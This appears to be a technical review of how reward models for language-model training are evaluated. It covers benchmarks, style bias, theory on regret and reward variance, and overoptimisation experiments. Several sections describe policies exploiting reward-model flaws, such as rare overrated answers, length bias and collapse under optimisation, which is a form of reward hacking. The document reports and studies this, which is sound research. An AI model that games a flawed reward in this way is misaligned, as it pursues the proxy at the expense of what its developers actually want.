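Accuracy was 28 points lower when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style than when the answers' styles matched. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, accuracy was only about 30%.

However, a high score on the hard level doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on the hard level but only 57.5% on the easy one, which suggests a bias towards plain answers. The gap between the two scores is a better measure of style bias than either score alone. The labels in chat can also be debatable. The concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the formatted wrong ones 489, so a reader might reasonably prefer a long answer with one minor error.

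*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports an average of 87.1% for a generative reward model, up from 70.1% for the 2024 leader. That was the highest score in the paper's comparison, which left out Skywork-Reward-V2. Nearly all the improvement came in mathematics (from 60.6% to 95.5%) and code (from 54.5% to 84.4%), probably because a model that reasons before judging can work out the answer. Chat rose only from 69.5% to 74.9%.

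Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed the wording of RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better. They tested ten of the highest-ranked public models from December 2024. Results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 show how much the damage varied:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
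| Add typing errors on neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with identical-looking characters | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Label each line of the right program "bad" and of the wrong one "good" | 93% | 22% |

The last change was designed to make the models fail, whereas paraphrasing is common in ordinary writing. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may sometimes have removed the difference that made one answer better. The format swap is cleaner evidence because it doesn't change the mathematics. It lowered the ten models' scores by 0 to 23 points, so some had relied heavily on the formatting and others hadn't.

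The most accurate of the seven scalar models also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chose the top-ranked model might therefore have picked one that was better only on RewardBench's exact wording.

Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On hard chat, the average drop in accuracy across all the changes shrank from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original items but rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the changed ones. The training also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases, which suggests that the model had learned to rely less on surface features in general.

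### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the material in the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. The team checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap in the final set.

They then collected answers from 20 models. In a separate test on 977 prompts, they found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, so using many models matters. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing gives 25%.

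The final score is the average over six domains. The last column shows the results for the highest-scoring model in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Domain | Prompts | Problem with the bad answers | How the team checked the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors | Two AI judges had to agree | 84.6% |
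| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach the wrong result | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Comply when they should refuse | AI judge with rubrics, then by hand | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different question | Checked the method, not every item | 98.4% |
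| Ties | 102 | Are not among the valid answers | By hand | 81.2% |

The top model's average is 84.1%. Reward models generally score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because they must rank the good answer above all three bad ones. A model that ranks the good answer above each bad answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the results were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The format probably lowers scores by less than this, because a good answer that loses to one bad answer is more likely to lose to the others too.

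Ties are prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every valid answer above every invalid one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the valid answers. Suppose a model gives 5.0 to red, 4.6 to green, 4.2 to violet and 3.8 to pink. The order is right, but violet is only 0.4 above pink, while red is 0.8 above violet. Training on these scores would push the policy harder towards saying "red" than away from saying "pink". If pink scored 3.0, the model would pass both parts of the test.

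Zhilin Wang doubts that every kind of reward model should meet this standard, particularly those trained on pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula implies equal scores for two answers that people choose equally often. But some developers discard ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so a reward model's training data may include few examples of equally good answers.

He also criticises the factuality labels, citing a "correct" answer that left out something the prompt required, and considers rules like avoiding the letter u too artificial to be useful. In June 2025 he was surprised to find Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 1st and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 23rd, with mathematics scores of 81.1 and 53.4. In the ICLR version, Pro is slightly ahead overall and scores 89.8 in mathematics to Flash's 85.2. That version reports each AI judge's score from the better of two prompting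 methods. Such a large change suggests that a judge's score can depend heavily on how researchers prompt it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and accuracy alone won't reveal this. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. The expert's reasons included that the losing answer never named the game and exceeded the length limit. o3 gave both reasons. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and noted that its heading said "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check whether the advertisements met the limit.

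They measure this with what they call rationale consistency. The calculation uses the explanations that experts wrote for their choices in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset:

1. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate, specific reasons and drops vague ones. The researchers keep examples with three to seven reasons.
2. The judge under test lists five reasons and gives its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't cover several of them.
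4. The total divided by the number of human reasons is the judge's consistency on that example.

In the Tips example, o3 matched three of the four human reasons and scored 0.75, while o3-mini scored 0. Over the whole test, o3-mini's accuracy was similar to o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Changing the model used for the matching step made little difference. The judges ranked in a similar order on creative-writing examples from other annotators.

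Training a judge only to give the right verdict made its reasons worse. Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on the HelpSteer3 examples and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Accuracy was also higher than with verdict-only training, rising from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a small set of difficult questions with checkable answers.

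This accuracy gain is the best evidence that the measure captures something useful, since the labels in those benchmarks don't depend on matching anyone's explanation. The consistency score is harder to interpret. A judge that finds a real flaw the expert missed gets no credit for it, and a second expert might list different reasons. The experiment with swapped answers showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict either. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results show only that judges rely on superficial cues, not that they try to deceive. The test also doesn't work on scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

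### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A benchmark is most useful to a developer if it predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained on them using PPO. The policies' results on other tests had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With only four reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

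Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test using best-of-N sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-N sampling, but weaker evidence that it detects small differences among the best ones, because the 113 models varied widely in quality. The researchers also deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice of answer mattered less.

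For PPO, the link was much looser. The same team trained Tulu 3 SFT on 17 reward models in turn. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so they are comparable only with each other:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts similar to PPO's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
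| Three built on Tulu models, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu models, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model but went through different post-training. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including Preference Proxy Evaluations, so it isn't specific to RewardBench 2. The finding rests on three reward models and one policy, so it may not hold for other model families. The researchers recommend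 applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the leading model itself.

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score didn't lead to a better policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The models with reversed labels did much worse, and the worst of them lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

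A fixed test is better at ruling out bad reward models than at choosing between good ones. A very low score is a strong reason to reject a model, as is a ranking that changes when only the formatting of the answers changes. A high score cannot establish that training will go well, because PPO can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmark. Best-of-16 sampling, by contrast, keeps giving the reward model the same kind of answers to score.

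## Theory: why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Ranking accuracy is an average over answers collected before the policy is trained. Training then raises the probability of whatever scores highest, so answers that the reward model overrates can go from rare to common. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast a policy learns and which answers it learns first.

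### Rare errors can take over

Theorists measure how poor a trained policy is by its regret, which is how much worse it is than the policy the same training would have produced with the true reward. The central result, from a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, is that low training error in the reward model does not guarantee low regret in the policy.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case that shows why. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy are good, with a true value of 0, and one is bad, with a true value of −1. The reward model correctly gives the good answers 0 but gives the bad ones 1. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.004. Only about 1 in 500 random pairs of these answers would contain a good one and a bad one, so a test on such pairs would rarely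 expose the error.

With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, a 1-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so bad answers with that lead rise from 0.1% of output to 96% under the ideal policy. With β at 0.2 they reach 13%, and with β at 1 only 0.3%. The same reward model can therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on how hard the developer optimises against it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general limit on regret:

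regret ≤ (1 / 2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward model's errors

The variance is measured on the answers the developer checks. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after optimisation and its probability among the checked answers, across policies optimised for the learned reward, the true reward or a mixture of the two. If the developer checks answers from the starting policy in the example, the variance is 0.004 and the coverage factor is about 957. With β at 0.1, the limit is 19, while the actual regret, including the KL penalty, is 1.6. The limit is loose, but it shows how a small error can lead to large regret when training makes an answer hundreds of times more likely.

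Labelling more answers from the starting policy is an inefficient remedy. Suppose 100 equally likely bad answers make up 0.1% of that policy's output in total, and labelling an answer corrects only that answer's score. Under the theorem in Dandapanthula and colleagues, there is a 95% probability that even after 71,000 labels, bad answers would make up at least 72% of the trained policy's output. About 1,500 labels would be enough if they came mainly from a trial policy optimised against the flawed scores, with extra weight on its rarer answers. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the difference should usually be smaller. The result still supports the common practice of labelling new answers as the policy changes.

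### Flat scores slow learning

A policy can also improve very slowly even when its reward model ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, meaning that the scores differ little across the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt.

Suppose a policy can write three answers, and a developer can choose between two sets of scores:

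| | Starting probability | True value | Flat scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Answer B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer C | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** |
| **Reward variance** | | | **0.00006** | **0.13** |
| **Probability of A after one update** | | | **20.1%** | **23.5%** |

The update uses the exact gradient, the direction that raises the average score fastest, with a learning rate of 1. It raises the average true value from 0.350 to 0.351 with the flat scores and to 0.375 with the spread-out ones. The spread-out scores produce about 25 times as much improvement, even though they are less accurate. However, their error doesn't involve the best answer. If they had put B above A, training would eventually have favoured the wrong answer.

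Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so with the flat scores it would select answer A from 16 samples 97% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which may help explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate poor answers well but give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

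Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different data mixtures and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was so perfectly accurate, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the other five, whose accuracy on the starting policy's answers was only 59–66%.

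Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. For accuracy on the starting policy's answers, the correlation was −0.28. Combining variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. The sample is very small and one of the six models was flat by design, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with ArmoRM itself, and it could start to fall.

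### Does rescaling within a group solve the problem?

GRPO would remove the problem in the example above because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The flat scores are the true values divided by 50, so both would give the same advantages after rescaling.

Rescaling also magnifies the noise in real scores, as it did with the inconsistent marks from Amazon's AI judge. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simply multiplying the scores did not change their results. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

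Whether rescaling helps seems to depend on how reliable the reward is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing rescaling improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry style model. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that rescaling, which in effect gives each prompt its own step size, helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model learn mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards. There was no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion parameters.

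Even with perfectly reliable rewards, GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no correct answer, and the policy will learn nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation even after GRPO divides by it. Without the division, the update would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so dividing reduces how much low variance slows learning but doesn't eliminate the effect.

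### Harmless errors

Shang and colleagues ask which individual scoring errors affect training. They study a softmax policy, which gives each answer a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising an answer's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other answer by about 2.7. If the answers have no features in common, exact-gradient training changes each logit at the rate

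probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Training makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's average. If the average is 0.5, a bad answer becomes less likely whether it scores 0.1 or 0.3, so confusing those two scores usually does little harm. But if the reward model mistakenly scores an excellent answer below average, training will suppress that answer.

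Errors on improbable answers also matter little at first. An answer with a probability of 0.1% that scores 1 above average gains 0.001 per unit of time, while one with a probability of 50% that scores 0.2 above average gains 0.1. The example in which rare bad answers took over assumed instead that training reached the ideal policy. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer an answer must be for the guarantee to hold, so an error on a rare answer may be harmless early on but become serious if training continues.

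### How a mediocre answer can trap training

The same formula shows how a correct score can cause trouble. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, a policy starts with a small chance of writing the best answer and a large chance of writing a fairly good one. The last column shows what happens if the reward model wrongly gives the fairly good answer −1:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Initial change in logit with correct scores | Initial change with the fairly good answer under-scored |
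|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Fairly good | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the fairly good answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's because the policy writes the fairly good answer ten times as often. The best answer's probability falls at first, even though the average reward is rising. Eventually the policy writes the fairly good answer almost every time, the average score approaches 0.8, and learning nearly stops. If the fairly good answer is scored too low, the best answer gains probability from the start.

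Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error and prove that it can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time when the best answer is rare enough. If p is the best answer's starting probability, their lower bound on training time with correct scores grows as p^(−14/13), while their upper bound with the under-scored answer grows as p^(−1). Making the best answer 1,000 times rarer increases the ratio of the first bound to the second by a factor of only about 1.7.

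The correct scores lead to slow learning because the reward variance collapses once the policy writes almost nothing but the fairly good answer. The variance at the start would not have predicted the slow learning, since it is higher with the correct scores (0.82) than with the under-scored answer (0.19).

Under-scoring every mediocre answer doesn't solve the problem. If a mediocre answer has a lot in common with the best one, learning either also teaches the other, and the policy may need the mediocre answer to score reasonably well in order to reach the best one. The trap is worse when their features point in opposite directions. A bad answer that wrongly receives a middling score can also trap the policy, even if the reward model still scores the best answer highest.

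Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, can make the best answer vanishingly rare even if the starting policy writes it at least one time in six. A KL penalty that always refers to the original policy doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. They propose a stronger penalty whose reference point is repeatedly reset to the current policy. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets can reach near-optimal policies efficiently, so the failure depends on the training algorithm as well as the scores.

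Shang and colleagues also found signs of the trap in a real language model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints taught the model both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

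### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to define a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 2, the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores 1.5. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version, because training will tend to suppress the rejected answer anyway. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, the ranking would be an error under both.

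They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Their published results give these rank correlations between each kind of accuracy and the increase in true reward:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | About 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
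| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure did better on both Llama models but made almost no difference on the other two. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had received no instruction training, so its own answers probably scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

Harm-aware accuracy was more useful for choosing a single reward model for Llama. The reward model that scored highest on it produced the largest improvement in both Llama policies, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy produced only 74% and 82% as much. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy was slightly worse, giving 78% of the largest improvement compared with 84% when choosing by ordinary accuracy.

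Neither kind of accuracy reliably predicted large drops in true reward. The small reward model internlm2-1.8b was the best one for training OLMo, but it reduced the true reward of the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 1.95. Its harm-aware accuracy for that Llama policy was 85.0%, the same as that of a Skywork model that increased the true reward by 0.39. Both kinds of accuracy were even less predictive when Shang and colleagues calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

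### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, which directly measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC first removes differences that can't change which policy is best, such as reward being moved from one step to another, and then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate. If the reward depends only on the complete answer to a single prompt, there are no steps to adjust, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two sets of scores.

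EPIC is designed to ignore scale, so it would put the flat scores in the three-answer example at a distance of 0 from the true values, even though training on them is very slow. *STARC* (2023) proves a more general weakness, which is that no measure built like EPIC is "sound", so a small distance doesn't guarantee small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

A newer measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, compares rankings of policies instead. The method, described in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), generates a series of policies, each better than the last, and checks whether a candidate reward ranks them in the same order. It needs neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning. In grid worlds and continuous-control tasks, it evaluated reward models better than existing measures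 did.

Language models make both approaches much harder. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition between states, which is feasible only in small environments. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) could write about 10^940 different 200-token sequences. Developers can estimate a correlation from a sample, but the sample may miss rare answers that training later makes common. EPIC also needs the true reward for comparison. The policy-ranking method does not, but it needs a series of policies known to improve at every step. For open-ended conversation, establishing that order would usually require the human judgments that the reward model is meant to predict.

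### What the proofs assume

Shang and colleagues prove their results for one prompt at a time and for linear softmax policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each answer. In a real language model, training on one prompt also changes the features and the answers to other prompts. Razin and colleagues' theorem on slow learning covers ordinary language models and many prompts, but their proofs that one reward model can train a policy faster than another assume that each answer has its own independent logit.

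Both sets of proofs also use exact gradients, which account for every possible answer. In practice, training uses a few sampled answers per prompt, and the best answer may never be among them. Shang and colleagues found the same trap when they repeated their simulations with sampled answers, so it doesn't depend on exact gradients. Their results with real language models are less clear-cut because the correlations are weak.

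The assumption of a true reward is harder to test. The main experiments use ArmoRM as the true reward, so an "error" is a disagreement with ArmoRM, which is itself a reward model. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they used a different reward model or a GPT judge as the standard, but these could share ArmoRM's biases. When people want different things, there may be no single true reward.

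## Training experiments: which reward models produce better policies

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and see whether the policy's answers improve. This takes far more compute than running a benchmark, and the answers still have to be judged. A few teams have used human judges, but most have used another model.

### Gold evaluators and overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without paying for human labels at every step. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold evaluator, treating its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy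 against each smaller model, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers found that two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

best-of-N sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

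The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means that quality rises faster, and a larger β means that it turns down sooner. The peak is where the slope of each curve is zero:

| | Best-of-N sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

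If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at a distance of 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 150 samples. The score returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples, so best-of-N with a realistic N is unlikely to push the score below where it started. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, its gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting value by 55.

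Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than guessing, and training on the same labels four times didn't help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement,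 so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the reward model's score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a higher reward model score always raises the gold score, though by a smaller amount. With a variance of 3 for the gold score and 1 for the noise, each extra point of reward model score adds 0.75 points of gold score.

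The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts a benefit from retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Splitting the same distance into k equal rounds adds β × d × log k to the gain. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at the original peak from 1.4 to 3.2. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

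### What a gold evaluator leaves out

The gold evaluator makes mistakes too. One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold evaluator scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold evaluator scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

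The curves therefore show how far a policy departs from one reward model when it trains on an imitation of that model. They don't measure the gap between people's labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment's labels also had no noise. The gold evaluator and its imitators all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't detect.

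Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length during training didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. They wanted a rule that the earlier work had not found, relating the peak to the number of comparisons, M. They proved that in a simplified model, the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million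 would then raise the peak by only about 41%. Doubling the data would justify increasing the KL divergence by at most 0.7.

The experiments fit this rule closely, even when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward model, a formula using log M without the square root fit almost equally well, so the exact rule is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so part of the gain may come from more varied prompts. Like most gold-evaluator studies, this one used no human labels. It also selected or reweighted answers generated by the starting policy rather than training a policy.

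### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in six days, comparing the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which.

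The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1216 on the Arena's Elo-style scale, against 1178 for the original model. That gap means people would prefer its answers to the original's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a higher-scoring copy than the 20-billion-parameter one.

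The researchers then looked for measures that would have predicted this ranking without any training, and released the tests as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other contains sets of 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The best predictor was plain ranking accuracy on the votes. Its correlation with the final scores reached 0.80 when the researchers focused on the kinds of prompt where each reward model did worst. A policy may exploit a reward model's weakest area, which could explain why accuracy on these prompts was a better predictor than average accuracy. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known language models correctly predicted almost nothing about the final scores.

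RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had picked models near the top of that benchmark, where the remaining differences may reflect shortcuts or mistaken labels, so the correlation doesn't mean that a high score is harmful. It does suggest that RewardBench could no longer help a developer choose among the top-scoring models.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the positive result. With nine reward models, an observed correlation near 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of measures to find the best one. The votes used to predict the outcome, the votes that decided it and most of the training prompts came from the same website. The reward models scored only answers from the original Llama model, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a policy starts producing new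 kinds of answer. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Malik and colleagues' later tests with PPO are consistent with this, since the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the weaker policies.

### Larger reward models and reinforcement learning

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four reward models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on the same kind of preference data. They then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard, a test graded by an AI judge, after a statistical correction for style. It also scored about 3 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than the policy trained with the smallest.

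The smallest reward model encouraged longer answers. The policy trained with it did well on Arena-Hard, but its score dropped substantially when the researchers corrected for style. Yet this reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, only three points below the largest one. In the team's experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring reward model did not always produce the best policy.

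A KL penalty, a different way of averaging over long answers, and a limit on extreme rewards together extended stable training with the small reward model from 350 steps to 950. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these changes. This fits the gold-evaluator result that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation. However, the KL penalty was more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

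The team also trained only on prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. Optimising for preferences raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on Arena-Hard from 70.0 to 90.1 but lowered its score from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions. A developer who had watched only the reward and Arena-Hard would have missed this drop. A later training stage with program-checked rewards reversed it.

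### Two judges with similar benchmark scores

Benchmark accuracy can also fail to reveal that a reward model will ruin a policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of knowledge, coding and conversation, but with RRM-32B, its average score collapsed.

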